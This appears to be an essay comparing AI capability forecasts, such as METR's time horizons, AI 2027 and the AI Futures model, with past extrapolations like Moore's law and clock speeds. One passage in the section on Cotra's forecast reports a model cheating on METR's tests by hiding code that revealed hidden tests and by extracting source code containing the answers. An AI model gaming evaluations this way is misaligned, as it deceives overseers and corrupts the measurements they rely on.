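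Kwa replied that METR has measurements going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit them badly. He guessed that the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would do best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the full record, and their scores moved closer together, to within about three points. But the longer record has a kink around the middle of 2024 that no single smooth curve follows well. The early data therefore show that the pace changed once, as Epoch AI's test on later models also suggested, but not which smooth curve to extend. Moss wanted to try two straight lines with a break around the release of o1 but did not run that fit.

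### Reasons to expect faster growth

The data do not settle the shape of the trend, so forecasters turn to arguments about what drives it. Kwa thinks one argument for eventual superexponential growth is good. An AI that outperforms people at every task length might never fall to a 50% success rate, which would make its time horizon infinite. If companies build such an AI on some date, the trend must reach infinity by then, which exponential growth cannot do.

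The *AI 2027* forecasters acknowledged a gap in this argument. METR measures absolute success rates, and people also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an AI somewhat better than people could still drop below 50% on very long tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, responds with a thought experiment about a programmer who works 100 times as fast as others, can make 100 attempts in the time allowed, and recognizes a correct result. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds 87% of the time. But real attempts are not independent. Fithian found that an AI that fails a task once usually fails it every time, so 100 attempts would help much less than this.

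Even if the argument is right, it does not establish when growth starts to speed up. The trend could stay exponential until horizons reach a year or a century and speed up only after that, too late to affect when they reach one working month.

Lifland also argues that each doubling may require fewer new skills as tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while going from a thousand-year to a two-thousand-year task mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing mistakes, which a project requires over and over. An AI that has learned these skills for a four-month project may need little more for an eight-month one. Based on his own programming, Lifland guesses that this effect becomes substantial for tasks somewhere between weeks and months long.

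The computational physicist who writes as titotal doubts that this carries over from people to language models. There is far more training material for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials, but a year's job needs someone with years of experience. People also learn while they work on a long project, whereas improving a model requires its developer to train a new one. On the *AI 2027* curve, the horizon eventually goes from a thousand working years to ten thousand in about five weeks, and titotal asks what could improve a model that much so quickly.

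AI could also speed up its own development. If models do part of the research, each month produces more progress, and the doubling time shortens even if every doubling stays equally hard. The best evidence of this so far is the 1.9-fold speedup that METR found in Anthropic's benchmark scores. However, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive proof that AI was the cause. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 131 days would become 69. Starting from 40 hours in mid-November 2026, time horizons would reach a working month in early April 2027 instead of mid-August.

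### Reasons to expect slower growth

Some of the recent growth may come from a gain that companies can make only once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the TH1.1 results, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing power that companies spend. Suppose a company spends 5% of its computing power on reinforcement learning. It can raise that amount tenfold without buying more chips by moving the share to 50%. After that, raising the share can at most double the amount again, and then the amount can grow only as fast as the company's total. Kwa and colleagues also wrote in their original paper that training models to act as agents might have given a one-time boost.

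Data could run short too. Lifland thinks that accounting for a data shortage would move his dates a little later, at least if companies can't rely fully on model-generated data. Both limits would lengthen the doubling time without setting a ceiling, so capabilities growing on a slower exponential would still reach every threshold, but later.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid, a curve with a ceiling, to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best-fitting sigmoid passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

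METR had also fitted a sigmoid and got an inflection point far in the future. The two fits probably differ because they use different error measures. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes. On that scale, overestimating GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes by a factor of two is an error of five minutes, while missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% is an error of 16 minutes. The last few models therefore determine nearly the whole curve, and a short stretch of the curve can look straight when plotted in minutes.

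They also proposed a reason for a slowdown. Their second model treats a horizon as the product of the language model's basic ability and an extra factor from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. When one levels off, the other can keep the total growing steeply for a while, so a series of sigmoids can look like one exponential. They estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning occurs.

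Ge and colleagues were careful not to overstate this result. They tested the curves only on the data used to fit them, their models had more adjustable parameters than METR's, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile.

### Checking the June 2025 inflection point

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. The simple sigmoid's inflection point is in June 2025, between the record-setting models o3 and GPT-5, whose TH1 horizons METR put at 94 and 138 minutes. Its ceiling is therefore about four hours.

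When the paper came out in February 2026, METR had already estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes in its January note. That estimate alone could not rule out the ceiling, because the low end of its interval was 110 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6, which was also released in February, did rule it out, because the low end of its interval was 5.3 hours. By mid-November the reported time horizon was ten times the ceiling.

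The two-part model lasted longer but did no better. An exponential that starts from Opus 4.5 and doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run pace, reaches only 19 hours by mid-November 2026. The reported level was about twice that, although the two-part model predicted that growth would be falling below the exponential by then. Faisal reports that METR's November update found the exponential trend unbroken. The new task set makes the comparison rough but is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Reasoning could still have been a large one-time gain that ends later than the model assumed.

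### Why early data can't date a ceiling

The early part of a sigmoid contains almost no information about where it will level off. Doubling the ceiling L and moving the inflection point *m* later by one doubling time leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged, so early data fit a low ceiling with an early inflection and a high ceiling with a late one about equally well. In the first table, the sigmoid with the 334-hour ceiling was growing only 1.6% more slowly than a pure exponential when it passed 320 minutes. METR's intervals are far too wide to show a difference that small.

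The *AI 2027* forecasters had the same problem when they fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. When titotal repeated the fit without setting the ceiling in advance, the estimated ceiling was close to the current score, which neither titotal nor the forecasters believed. The forecasters had avoided that result by choosing the ceiling themselves.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who also wrote the story in *AI 2027*, collects failed attempts to predict when a trend will level off. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, energy forecasters predicted the same for the growth of solar power, and both were wrong for years. His top example is the paper by Ge and colleagues, because the next model released was far above their curve. Alexander accepts that every exponential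 ends. The airspeed record, for example, rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. But an engineer could have worked out that limit from the physics of the engines, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, the chance that it continues for at least *t* more years is 7 ÷ (7 + *t*), so the chance that it ends within two years is 22%. At 131 days per doubling, the trend would also take about two years to go from 40 hours to a working year.

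Alexander's rule measures a trend's age from the last time the trend changed shape, so its forecast depends on when that was. The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems to have changed in 2024. Measured from then, the trend is two years old and has a 50% chance of changing again within two years. That change could be a speedup or a slowdown.

### The growth parameter in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project builds the speedup into its forecasts with the *r* in the formula above, which it calls the doubling difficulty growth factor. In its model, *r* applies to effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Each doubling of the horizon requires *r* times the increase in effective compute, measured in factors of ten, that the previous doubling required. The model separately calculates how fast effective compute grows, taking into account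 the help that AI gives researchers.

METR's January note criticizes how much depends on this number. Changing it alone moves the arrival of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data on what it should be. The table applies four values of *r* to the worked example, which starts at 320 minutes with a doubling time of 131 days. The table treats *r* as a change per doubling in calendar time and leaves out any research speedup.

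| r | Working month | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (*AI 2027*) | mid-May 2027 | mid-October 2028 |
| 0.92 (the project's later median) | early June 2027 | late February 2029 |
| 1 (exponential) | early September 2027 | mid-June 2031 |
| 1.1 | late January 2028 | mid-January 2038 |

The arrival dates for the working-month threshold span eight months, and those for the threshold of 125 working years span more than nine years. Near thresholds depend mostly on today's pace, which forecasters can measure, while distant ones depend on how the pace will change.

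### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* came out, titotal published a long critique of its timelines model. The model forecast when the first superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave the superexponential curve with *r* at 0.9 a 40–45% probability.

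On that curve the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold. Lifland's threshold was ten years of work, which is 16.3 doublings above 15 minutes when counted in working years, and the curve reaches it in 37 months. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, the curve would take 45 months, eight months longer. On an exponential curve, the lower start would add more than 13 years. When a Reddit user put 15 nanoseconds into the full model, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

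Lifland replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting level should also lengthen the first doubling time. In his view, the speed of each doubling depends on how capable the models already are, so a lower start means an earlier position on the same curve. This makes the curve behave sensibly, but a forecaster then can't set the starting level and the doubling time separately, although the original model did so.

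titotal's other main objection was that the curves did not fit the past. Extended backwards, the superexponential curve missed METR's earlier horizons. The model's estimate of how much AI speeds up research also fell below 1 in earlier years, as though AI assistance had slowed researchers down. titotal then fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's points, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other only a few months. The project's forecasters agreed with this point.

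The speedup estimate below 1 came from a programming error. The code raised the research speedup by equal factors from 1.1 today to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, which gives 3.06 halfway and less than 1 in the past. Lifland had meant to apply equal factors to the speedup minus one, raising it from 0.1 to 7.5. The speedup is then 1.87 halfway and never falls below 1. Fixing the error moved the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

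The forecasters paid titotal $500 and made further corrections, some in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The corrections moved the median of the horizon method, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. They also defended publishing a flawed model, arguing that the alternative is to forecast by intuition alone. That is a fair defense of modelling, but the corrections show how much a precise-looking date can depend on a few lines of code.

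### The project's 2026 dates

The project's newer model forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the project had switched to METR's TH1.1 data. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

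In August, the project moved its dates slightly earlier again and reduced its reliance on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons for relying on them less. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one is enough, and the forecast depends too heavily on how superexponential the trend is. The project now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

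Kokotajlo assumes an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes about 21 months, until around May 2028. The starting level is uncertain in this method too. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today, and starting there with the same doubling time gives a date in the spring of 2030. The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

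A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since he chose the inputs for each method himself. He also compared events so far with *AI 2027*. They had moved at about 75% of its pace, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

All of these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown. Brendan, a third forecaster at the project, used the model to estimate a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, then lowered it to 60%, partly to allow for unforeseen problems.

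## Extrapolations that held and extrapolations that broke

Fitting past data does not show which curve a trend will follow next, but the dates in many older forecasts have now passed, so anyone can compare those forecasts with what happened. Each one assumed a starting level, a growth rate, a threshold and a curve. The forecasts cover quantities as different as clock speeds and exam scores, so their errors have no common unit. The ratio of two speeds provides one:

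pace ratio = doubling time the forecaster assumed ÷ doubling time that followed

A ratio of 1 means the quantity grew as fast as forecast. A ratio of 2 means it grew twice as fast as forecast and reached the threshold in half the expected time, and a ratio of 0.5 means it took twice as long as expected.

### Transistor counts and clock speeds

In 1965 Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he said the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, came out in late 1971 with about 2,300 transistors. Fifty years at Moore's slower pace is 25 doublings, which gives 77 billion transistors in late 2021. Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in October 2021, and Nvidia announced its H100, with 80 billion, the following March, a few months later than the extrapolation implied.

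The H100 has about 68 times the area of the 4004, which accounts for six of the 25 doublings in transistor count. The number of transistors per square millimeter doubled only 19 times, or about once every two years and eight months, so a forecast that applied the two-year figure to density would have been far too high.

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, also rose because transistors shrank. Intel's Pentium ran at 66 MHz in March 1993 and its Pentium 4 at 3.8 GHz in November 2004, so clock speed was doubling every two years too. Intel had once expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10 GHz, a speed the trend would have produced in August 2007. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 peaked at 6.2 GHz, which is 0.7 doublings in more than 19 years, compared with nearly ten on the old trend.

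The two trends separated because faster clocks needed something that higher counts did not. The heat a chip gives off per unit of area is roughly proportional to

transistors per area × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

In one generation of shrinking, each transistor becomes about 0.7 times as long and as wide. Twice as many fit in the same area, each has 0.7 times the capacitance, and they can switch 1.4 times as fast. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that engineers could also lower the voltage to 0.7 times its old value, which halves the voltage squared. Switching power is proportional to the number of transistors times capacitance, voltage squared and switching speed. It therefore changes by a factor of 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 1, so the new chip is faster and no hotter.

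By the mid-2000s, the supply voltage of chips was close to one volt, and lowering it much further made transistors leak current even when switched off. With the voltage fixed, each new generation of chips would have produced about twice as much heat. Chip makers instead held clock speeds nearly constant and used the additional transistors to put several processor cores on each chip.

In 2004, the estimates of clock speeds' starting level and growth rate were right, but the assumption that growth would stay exponential was wrong. A longer record would not have helped. Clock speeds had doubled about 12 times since the Intel 4004, roughly the same number of times as METR's time horizons doubled between GPT-2 and o3. People who understood the physics saw the problem coming. In 2001, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that if the trend continued, chips would soon give off as much heat per unit area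 as a nuclear reactor.

### OpenAI's estimate for training compute

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*. They estimated that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems had grown more than 300,000-fold in about five years, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. That is 18 doublings, one every 3.4 months. They gave reasons why the trend could continue, including chips designed for AI, but wrote that past trends could not show how long it would last.

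By OpenAI's count, training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3 came out 31 months later and took about 3.1 × 10²³, one doubling more. The 2018 trend, a doubling every 3.4 months, would have given nine doublings in that time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, seven doublings above AlphaGo Zero. The trend reaches that level in October 2019, but GPT-4 came out 41 months later, in March 2023. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, the doubling time was 9.2 months, so the pace ratio is 0.4 (3.4 divided by 9.2).

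Later estimates based on more data are less extreme than either figure. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems and found a doubling time of about six months since the early 2010s. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated growth of four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months.

AlphaGo Zero explains much of the difference. If training compute doubled every six months up to GPT-4, a typical leading system in October 2017 would have used about 1.2 × 10²² operations. AlphaGo Zero, which generated its training data by playing millions of games against itself, used nearly 14 times as much. Because it was the last point in the series, it made the slope too steep. The projection also started from its level, which made every projected value too high. Both errors moved the projected dates earlier.

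Cost would have ended the trend in any case. Staying on it until March 2023 would have required a training run of about 9 × 10²⁸ operations. On Nvidia A100 chips, then the standard hardware, running at a third of their peak speed and rented for a dollar an hour, that run would have cost around $250 billion. Companies could increase their spending very quickly while they moved from a few chips to thousands, but that was a one-time increase.

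### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One of them, MATH, consists of competition problems for high-school students, and the best score on it was then 6.9%. Another, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics.

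The forecasters' median forecast for MATH was 12.7% in June 2022 and about 52% in June 2025. Steinhardt wrote that he was surprised the forecast was so high. On the logit scale it was moderate, with the odds of solving a problem doubling about once a year. In June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%, close to the forecast for three years later. The odds had doubled 3.8 times in less than a year, about four times as fast as forecast.

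Minerva combined several gains that could each be made only once. It started from PaLM, a general-purpose model that scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages raised the score to 33.6%. Having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%. The forecasters could not have predicted this from past MATH scores, because the benchmark was only a few months old and had almost no earlier results to extrapolate.

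Google published Minerva at the end of June, just before the forecast's deadline. Until then, the best published score was 6.9%. If the paper had come out a week later, Steinhardt would have recorded the 12.7% forecast as too high. When scores move in jumps, a forecast for a fixed day can be too high or too low depending on when results are published.

On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1% in June 2022, and the best model reached 67.5%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% the following March. The forecast was again too low, though by a smaller margin. On both benchmarks, the forecasters assumed too low a growth rate.

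### METR's seven-month trend

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) checked whether the seven-month doubling time was stable. Without the set of very short tasks, horizons grew from 2023 to 2025 at a rate within 11% of the long-run rate.

The best model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 56 minutes. Extending the seven-month trend from there gives these dates:

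| Threshold | Date on the seven-month trend | When models got there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | mid-December 2026 | February 2026 | 10 months early |
| 40 hours | late April 2028 | about mid-November 2026 | 17 months early |

In January 2026 METR noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. Under the paper's seven-month doubling time, they would have grown by a factor of 2.4 in that period and taken 18 months to grow sixfold. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the week-long horizon reported in November 2026, horizons doubled every 116 days or so on average, 1.8 times as fast as the seven-month trend.

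Measurement problems don't explain a gap this large. Errors in the human times barely changed the doubling time in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, and nearly all of the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the flat stretch Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

The trend held in the sense that the data still lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as METR expected. A refit to every model since 2019 gives a doubling time of 196 days on TH1.1, only slightly shorter than before. METR had also said it was fairly confident of one to four doublings a year, and the recent pace of about three is within that range. Only the dates were wrong, because extending a seven-month doubling time from March 2025 assumes that progress over the next two years will match the average of the previous six.

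The paper's best-known forecast, a one-month horizon around 2030, is still open. Kwa wrote in the January note that the paper had done well on both the long-run slope and this date, but that judgment fits the slope better. A working month is about two doublings from the 40-hour horizon of mid-November 2026, so growth would have to slow to one doubling every 18 months or more to delay it until 2030.

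### AI 2027 and the update against it

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, a few weeks after METR's paper, and included predictions for that year. Its forecasters expected growth to speed up, so these early predictions can be checked for overestimates of progress.

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, would reach 85% by the summer of 2025. When METR published its results for GPT-5 that August, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, with the deadline at the end of the month. That is 52% of the expected gain in percentage points, 45% on the logit scale and 42% on a log scale of the error rate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a model passed 85% about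 seven months late.

The second prediction was that the 80% time horizon would rise from 15 minutes to four hours by the end of 2025. Another commenter called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against it and could not see how any model that year would reach eight times as much. No model did. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on TH1 and 42 minutes on TH1.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released that December, did better. METR later put its 50% horizon at about 6.6 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of at most about 80 minutes at the usual ratio between the two.

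No published measurement shows when a model reached an 80% horizon of four hours, but the date can be roughly estimated. If the best models had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in mid-November 2026, and 80% horizons are still 5 to 10 times shorter, their 80% horizons were between four and eight hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would have passed four hours between late July and mid-November, seven to eleven months later than predicted. The pace ratio is therefore between 0.5 and 0.6.

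Lifland agreed in the thread that events were moving more slowly than in the scenario. He said the curve was a simplified version of the full timelines model, and that the model's paths to a superhuman coder in 2027 did not strongly conflict with GPT-5's result. That is true because the model's simulations cover a wide range of paths, but most readers saw only the curve.

AI may have sped up research sooner than *AI 2027* projected, even though its benchmark scores were behind the scenario's schedule. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, roughly a doubling of the rate of progress, several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is inexact because the scenario gives a speedup of research on algorithms, while METR measured the growth of benchmark scores, which also depends on computing power.

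Ryan Greenblatt revised forecasts in August 2025 in response to the same results. METR's horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, but Greenblatt suspected a one-time jump with o3, followed by a return to roughly the historical pace. Greenblatt forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which puts a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. Greenblatt also lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

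Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes, a 170-day doubling time gives 15 hours in mid-November 2026, when the reported horizon was 40 hours. That forecast reaches 40 hours in mid-July 2027, eight months late. If the forecast starts from GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon of 214 minutes, it gives 24 hours in mid-November and reaches 40 hours only four months late. The pace ratio, actual doublings divided by forecast doublings, is 1.5 with the old starting figure and 1.3 with the new one.

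The apparent return to the historical pace also depended on the task set. On TH1, the horizon grew from 94 minutes for o3 to 138 minutes for GPT-5 in 113 days, a doubling time of 204 days. On TH1.1, the same two models had horizons of 121 and 214 minutes, a doubling time of 137 days. Greenblatt's evidence for a slowdown nearly disappeared when METR changed the tasks five months later.

Forecasts of a stronger slowdown did worse. In autumn 2025, METR published a horizon of 113 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, shorter than GPT-5's. A commenter in tdo's thread took this as a sign that growth was starting to follow a sigmoid, while admitting that one model was weak evidence. Opus 4.5 came out within two months, with a horizon of 289 minutes.

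### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes at the time. Reaching 24 hours by the end of 2026, 402 days after that model's release, would take 2.3 doublings, or one every 174 days.

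The figure was reasonable on the evidence available. METR's estimated doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days on TH1, which gives 26 hours by the end of the year when extrapolated from 289 minutes. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published TH1.1 with a doubling time of 131 days. Extrapolating from the same starting point at that rate gives 40 hours, which was the 80th percentile of her forecast.

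Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had come out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 100 hours by the end of December would take about three doublings in 329 days, or one every 107 days, close to the pace METR found for November's models. But the 12-hour starting point was doubtful. After correcting for noise, METR got 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, which would grow to only 64 hours at the same pace.

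METR had trouble measuring two models in June 2026. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 before the model's release, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating (METR, 2026). The model cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR also could not find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5, though it considered the results consistent with an advance roughly on trend.

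The next usable measurement is the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which put the horizon at about one working week. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach just over 50 hours by the end of December, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile from January and about half of her guess from March. Reaching 100 hours by then would take 1.3 doublings in six and a half weeks.

The measurement is too imprecise to fully settle which of her two guesses was closer. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, and METR's error bars have often been a factor of two in each direction. Around the projected level, that range would run from about 25 hours, almost exactly her January median, to just over 100 hours. Most likely, she assumed too slow a pace in January, by a factor of about 1.5, and then overcorrected in March, partly because the horizon estimate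 for Opus 4.6 was probably too high.

She also doubts that horizons of several weeks mean much. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project is often a collection of smaller tasks, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by dividing them up. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. If METR adopted such a measure, nobody could score long-task forecasts made in the old unit.

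### The forecasts side by side

The table gives each forecast with its assumptions, the result and the pace ratio. Where a forecaster gave only values, the table shows the growth rate implied by those values.

| Forecast | Starting level and growth assumed | Predicted | What happened | Pace ratio | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2,300 in 1971, doubling every 2 years | 77 billion in late 2021 | 80 billion in March 2022 | 1.0 | nothing |
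| Clock speed | 3.8 GHz in 2004, doubling every 2 years | 10 GHz in August 2007 | 6.2 GHz in 2024 | under 0.1 | curve |
| OpenAI, training compute | AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months | GPT-4's level in October 2019 | March 2023 | 0.4 | growth rate and starting level |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, MATH | 6.9% in 2021, odds doubling yearly | 52% in June 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 | about 4 | growth rate |
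| Steinhardt's forecasters, MMLU | best score of 2021, slow rise | 57.1% in June 2022 | 67.5% | above 1 | growth rate |
| METR, 50% horizon | 56 minutes in February 2025, doubling every 7 months | 40 hours in late April 2028 | about mid-November 2026 | 1.8 | growth rate |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | 64% in April 2025, steep rise | 85% in August 2025 | April 2026 | 0.4 | growth rate |
| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon | 15 minutes in early 2025, speeding up | 4 hours at the end of 2025 | late July to mid-November 2026 | 0.5–0.6 | growth rate |
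| Greenblatt, 50% horizon | 137 minutes in August 2025, doubling every 170 days | 40 hours in mid-July 2027 | about mid-November 2026 | 1.3–1.5 | growth rate |
| Cotra, 50% horizon | 289 minutes in November 2025, doubling every 174 days | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in mid-November | 1.5 | growth rate |

Only the transistor forecast held in every respect. METR's trend kept its shape, but its dates were wrong, and the other trends broke. The length of a trend's record doesn't explain whether it held, since clock speeds had risen for 33 years before they stopped rising. Engineers could keep adding transistors to chips by shrinking them, even after they could no longer lower the voltage, and by making chips larger when shrinking alone fell short. The semiconductor industry also used Moore's law as a planning target and for years published joint roadmaps of what each generation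 would require, which made the forecast more likely to come true.

The forecast growth rate was wrong in every AI case, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. METR, Greenblatt and Cotra gave the most weight to a long average, and because growth had recently sped up, they expected horizons to grow too slowly. OpenAI extrapolated from a short period of fast growth and *AI 2027* predicted further acceleration, and both forecasts were too fast. The rates were off by less than a factor of three in every case except MATH, which had almost no history. Errors of that size still moved the predicted dates by between four months and more than three years, depending mostly on how many doublings the forecast covered.

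Every outcome in the table is a score or a count that either reached the stated number or did not, so the threshold never appears in the last column. The table does not show whether a model that reaches the number can do the corresponding work, and errors on that question may be much larger. Naam calculates that the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work at 80% success, and 114 times as long as Google's.

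### What well-known cases can support

People remember forecasts for reasons connected to how they turned out. OpenAI's figure became well known because it was so extreme, and extreme estimates tend to have large errors. Moore's law is the standard example of an exponential trend because it lasted, while few people remember trends that ended after two or three doublings. A list of famous forecasts like this one therefore probably has too many big successes and failures and too few forecasts that were slightly wrong.

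The AI forecasts also amount to only three separate cases, and the growth rate failed in all three. METR, *AI 2027*, Greenblatt and Cotra count as one case because they all forecast the same series over the same 20 months, and one change of pace accounts for most of their errors. Even if growth rates caused only 37% of failures in general, three randomly chosen failures would all have this cause about 5% of the time. Three cases therefore can't show that growth rates are the usual cause, and these three weren't chosen at random.

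Another bias arises because some forecasts have not yet come due. In November 2026, a forecast for 2028 can be shown wrong only if the event came early. METR's date for a 40-hour horizon is in the table because models got there 17 months ahead of it. If growth had slowed instead, the forecast would still be open. *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, by contrast, can already be checked for errors in either direction. A list drawn up today will therefore make cautious long-range forecasts look too slow more often than they really are.

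A single well-known case can disprove a general claim. Clock speeds show that a dozen past doublings do not guarantee another, and METR's horizons show that a trend can stay exponential while the dates extrapolated from it are more than a year off. Estimating how often extrapolations fail requires a sample chosen before the results were known, such as Farmer and Lafond's thousands of forecasts of technology costs. Steinhardt's questions on four AI benchmarks, fixed in advance, are a small sample of this kind. By June 2022, progress had been faster than forecast on MATH and MMLU, close to the forecast on recognizing actions in videos, and slower than forecast on resisting images altered to fool a classifier.
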